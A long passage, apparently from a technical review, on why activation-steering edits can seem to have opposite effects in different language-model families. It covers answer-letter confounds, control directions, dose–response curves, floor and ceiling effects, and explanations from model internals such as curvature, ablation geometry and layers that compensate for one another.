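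In a larger test, the researchers also shuffled the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or with 1, 2, 3. The table shows how strongly each model followed the intended meaning, the old letter (or its counterpart, such as Z or 3 for C), and the old row.

| Model | Meaning | Old letter | Old row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
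| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter, while the other three models followed the letter more. The same split appeared under all five new keys on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The evidence that Qwen differs is weaker on the social task. In the simpler test that changed only the key, Qwen also followed the letter more when the edit was at the same depth, possibly because the letters stayed in their rows and Qwen responds strongly to rows.

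This kind of false reversal can still occur after harmonization. Suppose a researcher tests Qwen and Llama with the same new key, under which the old letter stands for the opposite answer. Qwen moves towards the intended meaning and Llama moves away from it. Here the models differ in how they respond to letters, not in how they judge behaviour. Averaging the results over every assignment of labels to letters cancels out a pure letter effect.

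Extracting the direction before the answer options appear only partly solves the problem. It cut the letter effect by 98%, but it also cut the already small effect on meaning by more than half. Researchers also can't assume that the letter effect will be the larger one. On a third task, judging whether actions are bad, OK or good, the average effect followed the meaning more than the letters under all five new keys, though those tests used different layers and a different strength.

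The layer and the answer format can also interact. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes a direction fitted on yes/no verdicts about whether an answer is correct. At 75% depth, one unit of dose raised the preference for "correct" by 2.39 with yes/no answers, 1.30 with the letters A and B, and 0.46 with the letters swapped. At 90% depth, the effect with swapped letters was −0.16. Two teams that chose different layers and letter orders could therefore report opposite signs for the same direction.

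The scoring rule can have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy on prompts in which the user was right. The score for the correct answer rose by 3.06 when they compared complete response options, but fell by 0.13 when they compared correct and incorrect continuations and adjusted for length.

An edit can have opposite effects on multiple-choice and free-form answers. Gao and colleagues tested a published sycophancy vector in two Llama 2 chat models. It lowered the multiple-choice measure by 0.48 but raised sycophancy in written answers by 1.11 on a scale from 0 to 10. The two tests used different protocols and doses, so answer format may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a reversal between models is more convincing if it appears in at least two answer formats.

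### Control directions and coherence

Adding any large enough vector can change a model's output. To measure this effect, researchers add random vectors with the same norm as the edit at the same layer. Suppose a formality edit lowers formality by 3 points in Llama, and random vectors lower it by 5 on average. The edit raised formality by 2 points relative to the random vectors, so the apparent reversal came from the effect of adding any vector of that size.

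Directions for unrelated concepts are a more demanding control than random directions, because they come from real activations. Wu and colleagues require both kinds of control. Their "Paris" direction must make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, the "Tokyo" direction must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither. Controls are easiest to interpret if they differ from the main experiment in only one way. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) changes a single component in each control and keeps the layer, strength, test cases and scoring the same.

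Coherence needs its own check, because an automatic score can be meaningless on broken text. In one of bamdad's Mistral runs, an edit at layer 2 seemed to raise formality by 15.6 on a scale described as running from 0 to 5, but the text was degenerate and repetitive. Herbster and colleagues accept a setting only if coherence is at least 90% of its level in the unsteered model with an aligned system prompt. The same relative dose can pass such a check in one family and fail it in another. At a dose of 0.284, Qwen's scores on two capability benchmarks fell from more than 50% to zero, while Llama still scored 36% and 37%.

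SteerCheck, the audit from Luo and colleagues, adds stricter controls, all matched by how much they disturb the model on neutral prompts. Some are random directions in the whole activation space, and others are random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. For the rest, the researchers rebuild the steering direction after randomly flipping the signs of the contrast pairs' differences. This keeps the data and the method but is meant to break the link to the behaviour.

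They applied the audit to a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The direction changed the behaviour score by 4.23, and the table compares it with 320 controls of each type.

| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Controls with a larger effect than the real direction | Cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, whole space | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, eight main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
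| Random sign flips | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

Random directions in the whole space raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real direction's effect, so comparing the edit only with the unedited model would overstate what this direction does. The sign-flipped controls had nearly as large an effect as the real direction, but many of them still pointed largely the same way, so the real direction's failure to clearly beat them is weak evidence that it isn't special. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar such controls are to the tested direction, which requires no further runs of the model.

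SteerCheck also tests the steering vector with its sign reversed. In Qwen, this changed the score by −3.90, nearly the same size as the original effect but in the opposite direction.

This test is especially useful for judging apparent reversals, as another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows. On a new set of factual claims, steering against sycophancy raised the score by 0.37 in Qwen3-14B but lowered it by 0.13 in Gemma-3-27B, with the same protocol and level of disturbance. A disturbance that hurts in both directions fits the Gemma results better than a sign reversal does, because the negated vector also lowered the score, as it was supposed to. If the direction had simply worked in reverse in Gemma, negating it should have raised the score.

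The comparison also covers only one layer per model, and Luo and colleagues added Gemma after seeing partial results for the other models. They don't present the difference as an effect of model family.

### Identical or tuned settings

Whether to use identical settings in both models or tune them for each depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that plans to reuse an edit without tuning needs to know if its effect reverses under identical settings, even if editing a different layer would remove the reversal. But that reversal is little evidence for or against a theory of how models represent honesty if the copied layer was a poor choice for the second model. Testing the theory requires tuned settings, which show what the edit can do once it has been adapted to each model.

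Herbster and colleagues tuned for the largest intended effect within the coherence limit. Their results therefore show that honesty steering can work in both families, but not how often an untuned edit would have the opposite effect.

A compromise is to tune each model by the same rule, one that doesn't depend on the outcome. Luo and colleagues set the strength using only neutral prompts. For some tests, they also chose each model's layer using only the contrast pairs, based on how well the pairs agreed with one another. The layer and coefficient can then differ between models while playing the same role in each, and the effect can still have either sign.

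Slough and Tyson recommend changing one thing at a time. For an edit, this would mean:

1. Run the same design in both families and measure the gap between the effects.
2. Stay with one model and vary the layer, dose, prompt format and answer format one by one, to see how far each choice moves the effect.
3. Repeat those variations in the other family.

If switching the answer key changes the effect in Llama by 6 points, a 4-point gap between Llama and Qwen under a single key is poor evidence that the families differ. The third step is necessary because a choice that matters a lot in one model may matter little in another, as the answer key did for Llama and Qwen.

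## Checking whether the effect keeps its direction within one model

If an edit's effect changes sign within one model, its average effects in two models can easily be opposite. The sign can vary between prompts, and on a single prompt it can vary with the strength of the edit. Checking for both requires little more than per-prompt results and a few extra edit strengths, so it should come before any explanation based on the models' architecture or training.

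### Variation between prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much steering effects vary between prompts. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. For every question they measured

m = (logit of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (logit of the other answer)

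where a logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means that the vector moves the question the wrong way. Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions had one.

Random sampling doesn't explain these slopes, because the logits come directly from the model rather than from sampled replies. Some of the shifts may be tiny, though, and a shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change which answer the model picks.

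The order of the answer options explained part of the variation. In the training questions, the matching answer was A as often as B, but the vector still worked better in some datasets when the matching answer was A and in others when it was B. If a behaviour's average effect is close to zero, a test set where one letter is the matching answer more often could change the sign of that effect.

The datasets ranked similarly in the two models (rank correlation 0.77), and Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This suggests that a behaviour that steers unreliably in Llama will probably steer unreliably in Qwen too, but it doesn't show that the effect has the same sign in both models.

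In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for what distinguishes the reliable vectors. They tested one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 36 datasets of the same kind. They computed each vector as a difference of means at layer 13, using 250 questions, and tested it on 500 others. They also tried seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or a filled-in answer.

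About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. No prompt type was clearly better than the rest. On the six datasets that steered worst, some prompt types gave a negative average effect, so the sign of the effect could depend on the form of the training prompts.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One is agreement. Each training question gives a difference between two activations, one with the matching answer and one with the other answer. Steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions. The other is separation, measured along the line between the two sets' means:

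d′ = (distance between the means) ÷ √(average of the two variances)

If both sets follow normal distributions with equal spread, 31% of the activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint at a d′ of 1, and about 2% do at a d′ of 4. Higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way.

The length of the added vector may explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. Braun and colleagues added the mean difference without rescaling it, and the mean is shorter when the individual differences point in different directions, because they partly cancel. But a shorter vector should mostly make the shifts smaller rather than reverse them, so this doesn't explain why low agreement went with more shifts in the wrong direction.

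Researchers can compute both predictors before they steer anything. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by the lead author, Braun (2026), adds that most datasets needed about 150 pairs before the vector closely matched one built from 500 pairs (cosine similarity above 0.95). Less steerable datasets generally needed more. The unstable formality direction that bamdad found in Mistral came from only 69 pairs. But these tests compare behaviours within one model, so it is still unclear whether low agreement in one family and high agreement in another would predict a reversal.

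Two studies from 2026 look more closely at the prompts on which steering fails:

- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts the prompts on which steering didn't produce the target token. In the most common group, with 30–90% of the failures, the activation had a negative component along the steering direction before any steering. These prompts may have moved the right way but not far enough.
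- *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) finds that about a quarter of prompts barely respond at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 almost always moved the logits, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. The paper calls these prompts "anti-steerable", the term Tan and colleagues use for prompts that move the wrong way, so the two shares aren't comparable.

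### How the mix of prompts can reverse an average

As the example of the edit against looping showed, a different mix of prompts can reverse an average effect even if the effect on each kind of prompt stays the same. Two models can also differ in this way when they get identical prompts. Suppose an edit raises the share of formal replies by 20 percentage points on prompts where a model is undecided between formal and casual, and lowers it by 10 points where the model is already committed to one of them. If the model is undecided on a share p of the prompts, then

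average effect = 20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10

The edit's average effect is +11 points in a model that is undecided on 70% of prompts and −4 points in one that is undecided on 20%. The sign changes when the model is undecided on a third of prompts (p = 1/3).

Giving both models the same prompts doesn't prevent this, because a prompt that leaves one model undecided may be an easy case for the other. A researcher needs to know how the unedited model behaves on each prompt, and then needs the edit's effect for each kind of prompt separately. For example, the researcher could run each unedited model 20 times per prompt and count a prompt as undecided if between 20% and 80% of the replies are formal. If the effects are +20 and −10 in both models, the mix explains the whole 15-point gap:

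(0.7 − 0.2) × (20 − (−10)) = 15

If the effects within the groups differ between the models, the mix explains only part of the gap, or none of it.

The runs used to sort the prompts shouldn't also serve as the baseline for the effect. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) shows why with invented patient scores. The true scores have a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, and each measurement adds error with a variance of 64. A patient who scores 70 once will score, on average, 50 + (100/164) × 20 = 62.2 on a second measurement without treatment. If formality ratings had the same mean and variances, prompts picked for a rating of 70 would appear to drop 7.8 points on average after an edit that does nothing. Using a fresh set of unedited runs as the baseline avoids this error.

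In the SteerCheck audit, Luo and colleagues found an edit that has opposite effects on two kinds of prompt. They tested steering against sycophancy on 64 facts, each in one prompt where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering raised the score for the correct answer by 0.31 when the user was wrong but lowered it by 0.29 when the user was right. The vector seems to make the model contradict the user whether or not the user is right. With these effects, the average change would be +0.07 on a test set where 60% of users are wrong and −0.05 on one where 40% are wrong. Testing only with users who are wrong would not reveal the drop in score when the user is right.

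### Variation with strength

Comparing two models at one edit strength is fairly safe if effects grow steadily with strength. Researchers usually expect this because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt quotes two parts of the hypothesis from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic: a more intense concept corresponds to a longer vector along its direction, and a combination of concepts corresponds to the sum of their vectors.

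There is good evidence for a modest version of the hypothesis. Classifiers that read a single direction can predict sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and steering along such directions often changes behaviour as expected. There is also reason to expect linear structure, because networks consist largely of linear maps and normalization favours storing information in a vector's direction rather than its length. But researchers have found that some models arrange the days of the week in a ring, and that small recurrent networks can store different content at different distances along the same direction. Braun concludes that some concepts are approximately linear, but that the strong version, in which all or nearly all are, is almost certainly false for transformer language models.

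Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly but argues that researchers shouldn't rely on it. The main evidence is the vector described earlier, which steers towards four different tasks at four strengths. If an ordinary vector behaved even partly like this, the same coefficient could raise formality in one model and do something else in another, even if both models go through the same sequence of effects as the strength increases. Matching doses relative to activation norm helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the two models are at the same point in the sequence.

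In Hewitt's other result, the sum of two vectors steers towards an unrelated task, so a combination of edits needs its own test even if the effect of each edit is known.

Success at modest strengths is also weak evidence that the relationship is linear in general, because, as Tan and colleagues point out, even a curve looks straight over a short enough range.

An effect can even reverse when the push itself is perfectly linear. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model in which steering at strength α changes each token's logit by α times a fixed number M. This number is larger for tokens that are more typical of the concept. The token's probability is then

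p(α) = p(0)e^(αM) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

and it changes with strength at the rate

p(α) × (M − average M at strength α)

A token gains probability only while its M is above the average. Stronger steering raises that average by shifting probability towards tokens with high M, so eventually every token except those with the highest M loses probability.

Suppose two made-up models, A and B, open their replies with "Hey" (M = 0), "Hello" (M = 1) or "Greetings" (M = 2). Without steering, the probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1% in model A, and 50%, 40% and 10% in model B. The table shows how steering towards formality changes the probability of "Hello".

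| Strength α | "Hello" in model A | Change (points) | "Hello" in model B | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | – | 40.0% | – |
| 1 | 20.1% | +11.1 | 46.7% | +6.7 |
| 2 | 31.5% | +22.5 | 33.2% | −6.8 |
| 4 | 13.8% | +4.8 | 6.8% | −33.2 |
| 6 | 2.2% | −6.8 | 1.0% | −39.0 |

At a strength of 2, the same edit makes "Hello" more common in model A and less common in model B, although the models differ only in their starting points. At strengths of 1 and 6, the edit shifts the frequency of "Hello" in the same direction in both models.

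This reversal depends on which outcome is measured. "Hey" becomes rarer at every strength in both models, so a score that also counted "Greetings" would show formality rising throughout. In the theory, the total probability of the target concept never falls as strength increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found similar rises and falls for single tokens in eleven real language models. The share of replies that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where punctuation replaced the relevant words. Outcomes that count particular words are therefore more likely to reverse than ratings of the whole reply.

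### Comparing whole dose–response curves

A dose–response curve shows the outcome at a range of strengths. The curves can have different shapes even within one model, as Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) show in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families while the models wrote summaries. These are the average scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles:

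| Steering target | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment (score from −1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Focus on a topic (topic score) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Simple language (reading difficulty) | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity (score from 0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Sentiment and topic focus rise at every step, as the linear hypothesis predicts. Reading difficulty falls and then rises slightly, but the scores at a strength of 2 vary so much that the rise could be noise. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the topic score rose up to a strength of 2 and was lower at 5, where the text degraded.

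Summarizing an edit's effect across different strengths as one number can give the wrong sign. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the targeted trait usually became stronger at first, then peaked and declined, while coherence fell steadily. The overall slope was negative for most traits, so someone who saw only the slope would conclude that these vectors work in reverse, although they work as intended at low strengths.

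If both models' curves rise throughout, a difference in sensitivity can change the size of the effects but not their sign. So if the effects have opposite signs at the same positive strength, one model's curve has dropped below its starting point. The full curve shows whether it fell from the start, which would be a real difference in direction, or rose first and then fell back.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found a similar problem when comparing two uses of the same model. Pinto measured the effect of steering at different strengths in six models, both in ordinary chat and as agents with tools, then divided the agent effect by the chat effect. In all five comparisons that could be scored, this ratio was above 1 at one strength and below 1 at another, so the setting in which steering appeared to have more effect depended on the strength tested.

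Pinto recommends comparing the curves' midpoints, the strengths at which the response is halfway between its two extremes. This requires testing at least five strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest and some on each side of the midpoint. But a fitted midpoint can mislead if the curve includes strengths at which the text collapsed. In one model's agent setting, the response reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43. The fitted midpoint was 20.4 units higher than in chat, but the halfway point read directly from the data was 3.6 units lower. Pinto excluded this case.

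The curves used to compare families should cover both directions and enough low strengths to show the initial slope. They should also show the share of broken replies at each strength, so readers can see where the comparison stops being meaningful.

### Floors and ceilings

A score with a minimum or maximum can make equal responses look unequal. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* gives another example, in which every patient's underlying health improves by 15 points. Patients who start at 40 and 80 gain 15 points, but one who starts at 95 gains only 5 because the scale stops at 100.

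A ceiling on the score can reverse the sign of an edit's average effect, even though it can't turn a gain on any single prompt into a loss. Suppose an edit raises underlying formality by 15 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 10 on the rest. If a model starts at 50 on all of them, the average effect is (15 − 10)/2 = +2.5. If another model starts at 95 on the first half and the score can't exceed 100, its gain there is only 5, and the average effect is (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5.

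Floor effects can also hide a reversal. In the summarization study, toxicity in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero until the strength reached about 2. If an edit made one such model less likely to write toxic text and another slightly more likely, both would still score close to zero. A result of "no effect" in both families would then be weak evidence about the edit's direction.

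For outcomes that are shares, log-odds remove some of this distortion:

log-odds = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises a share of 50% to 73%, but a share of 99% only to 99.6%. On this scale, abliteration's effect on longer horizons in Fafuła's study is two to three times as large in Qwen as in Gemma, instead of more than 100 times as large. Log-odds don't help when a behaviour never occurs, because the log of zero is undefined. Choosing prompts on which both unedited models score near the middle avoids that problem, but the result then applies only to such prompts.

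Sometimes the edit itself creates a floor effect. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) measures how steering changes the length of a model's reasoning. When steering towards shorter reasoning is too strong, the model ends its reply immediately, which looks like a very large effect. In the other direction, replies can run up to the length limit and then collapse. If one model collapses at a lower strength than another, the same strength could seem to shorten reasoning in the first and lengthen it in the second. To avoid this, the study measures the effect on length only at strengths where no more than 10% of replies fail in this way. It includes the other strengths when measuring accuracy, because a collapsed model's wrong answers still count as errors.

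## Explaining a reversal from the internals of the models

Suppose a formality edit raises formality in a Qwen model and lowers it in a Llama model. If the reversal persists with matched recipes, at several doses, and on prompts where neither model is near a floor or ceiling, the cause is probably inside the models, where researchers can look for it directly. There is good evidence that models differ in most of the ways discussed here, but much less evidence that any of these differences has reversed the effect of an edit.

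### What decides the sign of a small edit

Let S be the output score of interest, for example the logit of a formal opening minus that of a casual one. The layers after the edit turn the activation h into S. If the edit adds αv, then

S(h + αv) − S(h) ≈ α g·v + ½α² vᵀHv

The gradient g lists how fast S rises as each entry of h increases, and the curvature matrix H describes how g changes as h moves. At h + tv, the gradient is about g + tHv, so S changes with t at a rate of about g·v + t vᵀHv. Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = α gives the two terms of the formula.

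When α is small, the first term dominates, and the effect has the sign of g·v. The direction v comes from activations at the edited layer, but g depends on how later layers use those activations. Two models can therefore represent formality in the same way and still respond to the edit in opposite ways.

For example, suppose the extracted direction in both models is 0.8 of formality and 0.6 of a correlated feature, such as length. Model A has g = (1, −0.5), so its score rises with formality and falls with length. Model B has g = (0.3, −1). The effects per unit of α are

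Model A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = +0.5

Model B: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.36

Formality on its own raises the score in both models. The edit reverses because model B responds weakly to formality and strongly to length.

Curvature can reverse the effect of an edit at larger doses. If vᵀHv is −0.5 in model A, the total change is 0.5α − 0.25α², which is positive for α between 0 and 2 and negative above 2.

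A researcher can compute g with one backward pass per prompt, average g·v over the test prompts, and check the predicted sign by steering at a small dose. If g·v has opposite signs in the two models, the next step is to find out why. If the signs match, the reversal arises only at larger doses, which suggests curvature.

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated the curvature for steering vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The largest value was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. They then removed each vector's component along the 15 most curved directions, which accounted for only 1–5% of its squared length. The cleaned vectors did better in open-ended text in all 25 comparisons. At one Mistral layer, for example, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

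The evidence that the most curved directions reverse behaviour is weaker. Steering along them left the target token less probable than its opposite on 53–100% of inputs, but random directions did the same on 60–86% in most conditions. The score also doesn't correct for how probable the two tokens were without steering. High curvature can explain large and erratic effects, but not why they would be negative on average.

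Azizi and colleagues also report that the ordinary toxicity vector had the wrong sign in Llama, but not in Qwen or Mistral. This could be a reversal between families, or it could be the result of a noisy direction in Llama. Llama's score was only −0.010, and they built each vector from 20 pairs of texts, whereas Braun found that most vectors need about 150 to settle.

### Directions that mix in other features

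In the worked example, length was part of the formality direction in both models. But in practice, the extracted direction could contain different features in each model, because it picks up whatever else differs between the two sets of texts.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained linear classifiers on models' activations to separate AI-written from human-written German text. In both Gemma 3 and Qwen3, classifiers trained on newspaper passages rated human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones. The classifiers had learned properties that mark AI writing in newspapers but human writing in chats. Since the reversal occurred in both families, it comes from a difference between the texts rather than the models.

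A difference between contrast texts could be mistaken for a difference between models if each model writes its own texts, as Claude did in the study by Sofroniew and colleagues. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this by having Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write a set of emotion stories, then extracting emotion vectors from both sets in both models. They correlated the second main axis of these vectors with human ratings of arousal, which runs from calm to excited. With Gemma's stories, the correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. With Apertus's stories, it never exceeded 0.21 in either model. If each model had used only its own stories, Gemma would have seemed to represent arousal more clearly than Apertus, even though the difference came from the stories.

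The same crossed design can test whether mixed features explain a reversal. The researcher builds the edit from each set of texts in each model. If the sign of the effect depends on which texts were used, mixed features are the likely cause. If it depends on the model instead, these texts aren't responsible. A researcher who suspects a specific feature, such as length, can also remove its direction from v and repeat the edit. In the worked example, removing it would make both effects positive.

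### Concepts that form at different depths

At each layer, Van der Ben and colleagues also correlated the main axis of the 171 emotion vectors with human ratings of valence, or how positive or negative an emotion is. In the two models, the correlations peaked at similar values, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude, but at very different depths.

In Apertus, which has 32 layers, the correlation stayed near zero until about layer 17 and passed 0.60 at layer 21. It peaked at 0.72 with Apertus's stories and 0.76 with Gemma's. In Gemma, which has 42 layers, the peaks were 0.79 at layer 13 and 0.83 at layer 16. With Apertus's stories, Gemma's correlation fell to near zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers.

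An edit at two-thirds of a model's depth would fall at layer 21 in Apertus, just after valence becomes the main axis, but at layer 28 in Gemma, long after valence has stopped being the main axis. In Trott's terms, the models may match in function but not in position.

Gemma may still represent valence where the fall occurs, but along a less prominent axis, since the overall arrangement of its emotion vectors stayed similar across all layers. A steering vector for "happy" could still work there. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't steer either model, and they leave open whether architecture, training data or post-training explains the two profiles.

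Direct evidence therefore supports the difference in depth, but its role in any reversal is conjecture. An edit at an unsuitable layer seems more likely to have no effect than the opposite effect, unless the vector there carries another feature that pushes the other way. A researcher can test whether depth is the cause by steering each model at the layer where it represents the concept most clearly. If the effects then have the same sign, depth explains the reversal.

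### Later layers that respond less selectively

A model may also respond to a steering vector partly because the vector is large, and not only because of the concept it carries. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*) tested this in a Qwen model and a Llama model. They had the Qwen model turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and the Llama model translate English words into Spanish.

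Each prompt contained ten worked examples with their answers shuffled, which hides the task. The researchers tried to restore the correct answer by editing the activation at the last token. As a baseline, they replaced that activation with the one from an unshuffled prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table shows the effects of other edits as a share of the gain from this replacement, measured on 64 new prompts per model.

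| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the activation from the unshuffled prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector, shrunk to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add one of four control directions of equal length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

"Natural size" means the distance between the activations on the shuffled and unshuffled prompts. At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times the typical natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Edits this large are far outside the range where the local formula is reliable. The first two edits did almost nothing, though they should have helped if steering worked by recreating the model's normal activation at that layer.

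The controls show that Llama was more selective than Qwen. Llama responded to the correct function vector and little else. In Qwen, three of the controls, including a function vector for a different task, worked at least as well as the correct one. Only the random direction was clearly weaker.

All four methods of making a control direction had a positive average effect in Qwen, but at least one had a negative average effect in Llama. The tasks, layers and relative doses differed, so this doesn't establish a difference between families. But it shows how a reversal could arise even if the models represent the concept in the same way.

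Natural-sized edits can work in other settings. Shih and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write down the changing state of a puzzle, then altered one hidden bit of that state in the model's activations. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. In the first version, a function vector produced the target state 64% of the time, although at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the state. Two edits can therefore affect the output similarly while changing different things inside the model.

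To check whether a reversal is specific to the concept, a researcher should add several meaningful but unrelated directions of equal length in both models. If these directions also have opposite effects in the two models, the reversal probably isn't specific to the concept. It also helps to repeat the edit at natural size. A reversal at that size would suggest that the models use the concept differently, although the effects may be too small to measure.

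### Ablation that removes the average activation

Ablation subtracts v(v·h), so in the local formula α is −v·h and the effect is about

−(v·h)(g·v)

Its sign depends on the component that is already there, as well as on how later layers use the direction. Part of that component comes from the model's average activation and has nothing to do with the particular prompt. With made-up numbers:

| | Model A | Model B |
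|---|---|---|
| g·v | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average v·h | 4 | −4 |
| Effect of steering with α = 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Effect of ablation | −2 | +2 |

Both models use the direction in the same way, and steering agrees, but ablation has opposite effects.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, work out the geometry for the last layer, where it is exact. Ablating v there changes the logits to

(a positive number) × [old logits − √d cos(h, v) f]

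where d is the width of the stream and f is a fixed list of how strongly v promotes each token. If the cosine is positive, the tokens that v promotes become less likely, and if it is negative, they become more likely.

The cosine measures the angle from the origin, but last-layer activations cluster far from it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average cosine was +0.32 on the prompts the direction was built to detect and −0.28 on ordinary prompts. Ablation therefore shifted activations in opposite ways on the two kinds of prompt, and a different mix of prompts could reverse the average effect.

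Dang and Ngo's correction removes the direction's component along the average ordinary activation before ablating. If μ is the unit vector along that average, the new direction is v − (v·μ)μ, rescaled to length 1. In the earlier two-number model, casual prompts average (1, 1) and the formality direction is (0.6, 0.8). Ablating the formality direction shrinks the average casual activation from a length of 1.41 to 0.2. Ablating the corrected direction, (−0.71, 0.71), doesn't change that average. But the formal and casual averages are only 0.71 apart along the corrected direction, compared with 5 along the original.

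Setting a single neuron to zero raises the same problem. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places such edits on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value on a statement and −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 5 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero is then a dose of +4 on the true statement and −4 on the false one, so the neuron makes both look more true than the true statement did before the edit. If the values were −1 and 1 instead, zero would be a neutral dose, halfway between the two. Setting a neuron to zero can therefore be a very different edit in one model than in another.

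The geometry is well established, but whether it explains a particular reversal needs testing. One option is to replace the component with its average on ordinary prompts instead of zero:

h' = h − v(v·h − v·m)

where m is the average activation on those prompts. If this removes the reversal, the average was the cause. This explanation fits poorly with the mixed signs that Siu and colleagues found for hallucination, because ablation with an offset gave the same pattern across Gemma, Llama and Qwen as ablation without one.

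### Later layers that push back

Later layers can also counteract an edit. If the next layer responds to a small added vector Δ by adding JΔ, where J is the layer's matrix of derivatives, the component along v after that layer is

α(1 + vᵀJv)

When vᵀJv is −0.5, half of the edit survives. At −1 nothing survives along v, and below −1 the component changes sign.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that adjacent layers partly undo each other even in unedited models. They saw this in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. When they scaled up one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the output, the next layer sometimes added part of it back.

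They also examined J for pairs of layers that showed this correction. Along the 50 directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's output (together at least 15% of its variance), the response was often close to −1, meaning the next layer cancelled them almost exactly. For some directions the response was about +0.5, so the next layer reinforced them. Such compensation explains a weak or missing effect more easily than a reversed one, which would require the response to be more negative than −1. Since Llama, Gemma and Qwen all show it, its presence alone can't explain a reversal between them.

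Ahmad and colleagues looked at compensation further downstream, in a Llama, a Gemma, a Qwen and a Mistral model that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons and measured the response of 81 later components. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which normally oppose the signal and ease off as it weakens, and 16 reinforced it. (They had picked components linked to words about truth, so these proportions may not hold more widely.)

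The counterweights were already active before any edit, so the apparent repair may be their ordinary response to a changed input. The counterweights didn't reverse the edit's effect. In all four models, setting the main neurons to their values on the opposite statement still cut the preference for the correct answer by more than half.

To test whether later components compensate for the edit, a researcher can record their activations in the unedited model and hold them at those values during the edit. If the edit then has its intended effect in the model where it had reversed, those components caused the reversal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) points out that some backup components look unimportant until the main ones are gone, so the researcher has to search for components to hold in the edited model as well as the unedited one.

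### Post-training

Developers turn a base model, trained to predict text, into an assistant by training it further on example dialogues and preferences. This post-training can change how the model uses a direction that already existed in the base model.

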